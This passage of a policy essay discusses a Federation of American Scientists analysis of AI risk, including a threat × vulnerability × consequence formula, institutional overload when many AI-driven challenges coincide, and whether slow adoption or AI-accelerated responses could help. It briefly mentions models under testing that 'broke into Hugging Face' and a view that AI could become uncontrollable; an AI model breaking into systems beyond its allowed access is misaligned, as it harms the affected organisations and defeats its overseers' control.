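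FAS concludes that AI risk arises when increasingly capable tools interact with the institutions and infrastructure where people use them, so it does not belong to any single field. This resembles a polycrisis, but the interaction is between a tool and an institution, and it can happen entirely within one field. One example is a hospital whose staff rely on an AI system they do not understand, even if every other system in the country is working.

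FAS uses a formula that is common in national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is who might cause harm and what they can do, vulnerability is the weaknesses that would let them do it, and consequence is the damage that follows. AI may increase all three, and moderate increases in each could combine into a large increase in risk. If risk is the product of the three, raising each by half would make it about 3.4 times as high (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5).

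The formula applies to one risk at a time. An analyst could calculate it separately for a cyberattack and for an epidemic, and both results could rise together simply because AI had improved, which would be a common cause. To show interaction, the analyst would need to link the two calculations, for instance by raising vulnerability to an epidemic after a cyberattack has shut down hospitals. FAS also expects AI to shorten the time available to respond, which raises the consequence of every risk. This is the closest the formula comes to representing overload.

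Its recommendations suit a period of many simultaneous challenges fairly well. FAS wants governments to hire more technical experts and build on that with five kinds of policy: better tests and early warning, controls on models and who can use them, care about where institutions deploy AI, support for defence over attack, and resilience when prevention fails. Most of these would be useful whichever challenge came first. But they would need many of the same experts, who are already scarce, so a government that began all of them during an intelligence explosion could add to its own overload.

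### Slow adoption and faster responses

FAS describes three views of AI's future. The "mirage" view is that AI is overhyped, and the "autonomous power" view is that it could lead to systems people cannot control. The view between them is that AI is a "normal technology", like steam or electricity, which institutions adopt gradually and unevenly. If this middle view is right, challenges may not arrive together.

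Electricity is an encouraging precedent because American factories adopted it slowly, as the economic historian Paul David describes in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1900 and about half around 1920. Owners had to redesign their buildings to get the full benefit. If AI adoption took as long and the ten challenges arrived over 40 years, an average of 0.5 would be in progress at once.

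Slow adoption would probably delay mass job loss, because employers have to reorganise work before AI can replace many people. It offers less protection against challenges that only require a few people to use AI. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face, and a group that wanted to make a new virus would not have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. Adoption can also be slowest in the institutions that have to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American and British civil servants who do sensitive work cannot easily use the best AI models available to the public. Criminals don't face these restrictions, so uneven adoption could mean that attacks come years before the defences against them.

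The other reply is that AI will speed up responses as well as problems. How much this helps depends on how much of the work AI cannot speed up. Suppose each challenge takes 24 months, including 6 for elections, notice periods and negotiations, and AI makes the rest ten times as fast. Each challenge then takes 6 + 1.8 = 7.8 months. With ten challenges in five years, an average of 1.3 are in progress at once, and the institution that can handle two can usually cope. If the fixed part is 12 months, each challenge takes 13.2 months and the average is 2.2, so the institution falls behind despite the speedup.

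Some of the fixed part comes from rules that governments could change. In 2020 American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the delay may have been partly due to a requirement to give 15 days' public notice. A government could arrange in advance to shorten such periods in emergencies, and could clear its officials to use secure AI models. It could do much less to shorten the time rival countries need to trust each other enough to sign a treaty, and handling several of the most dangerous challenges, including the arms race, depends on such trust.
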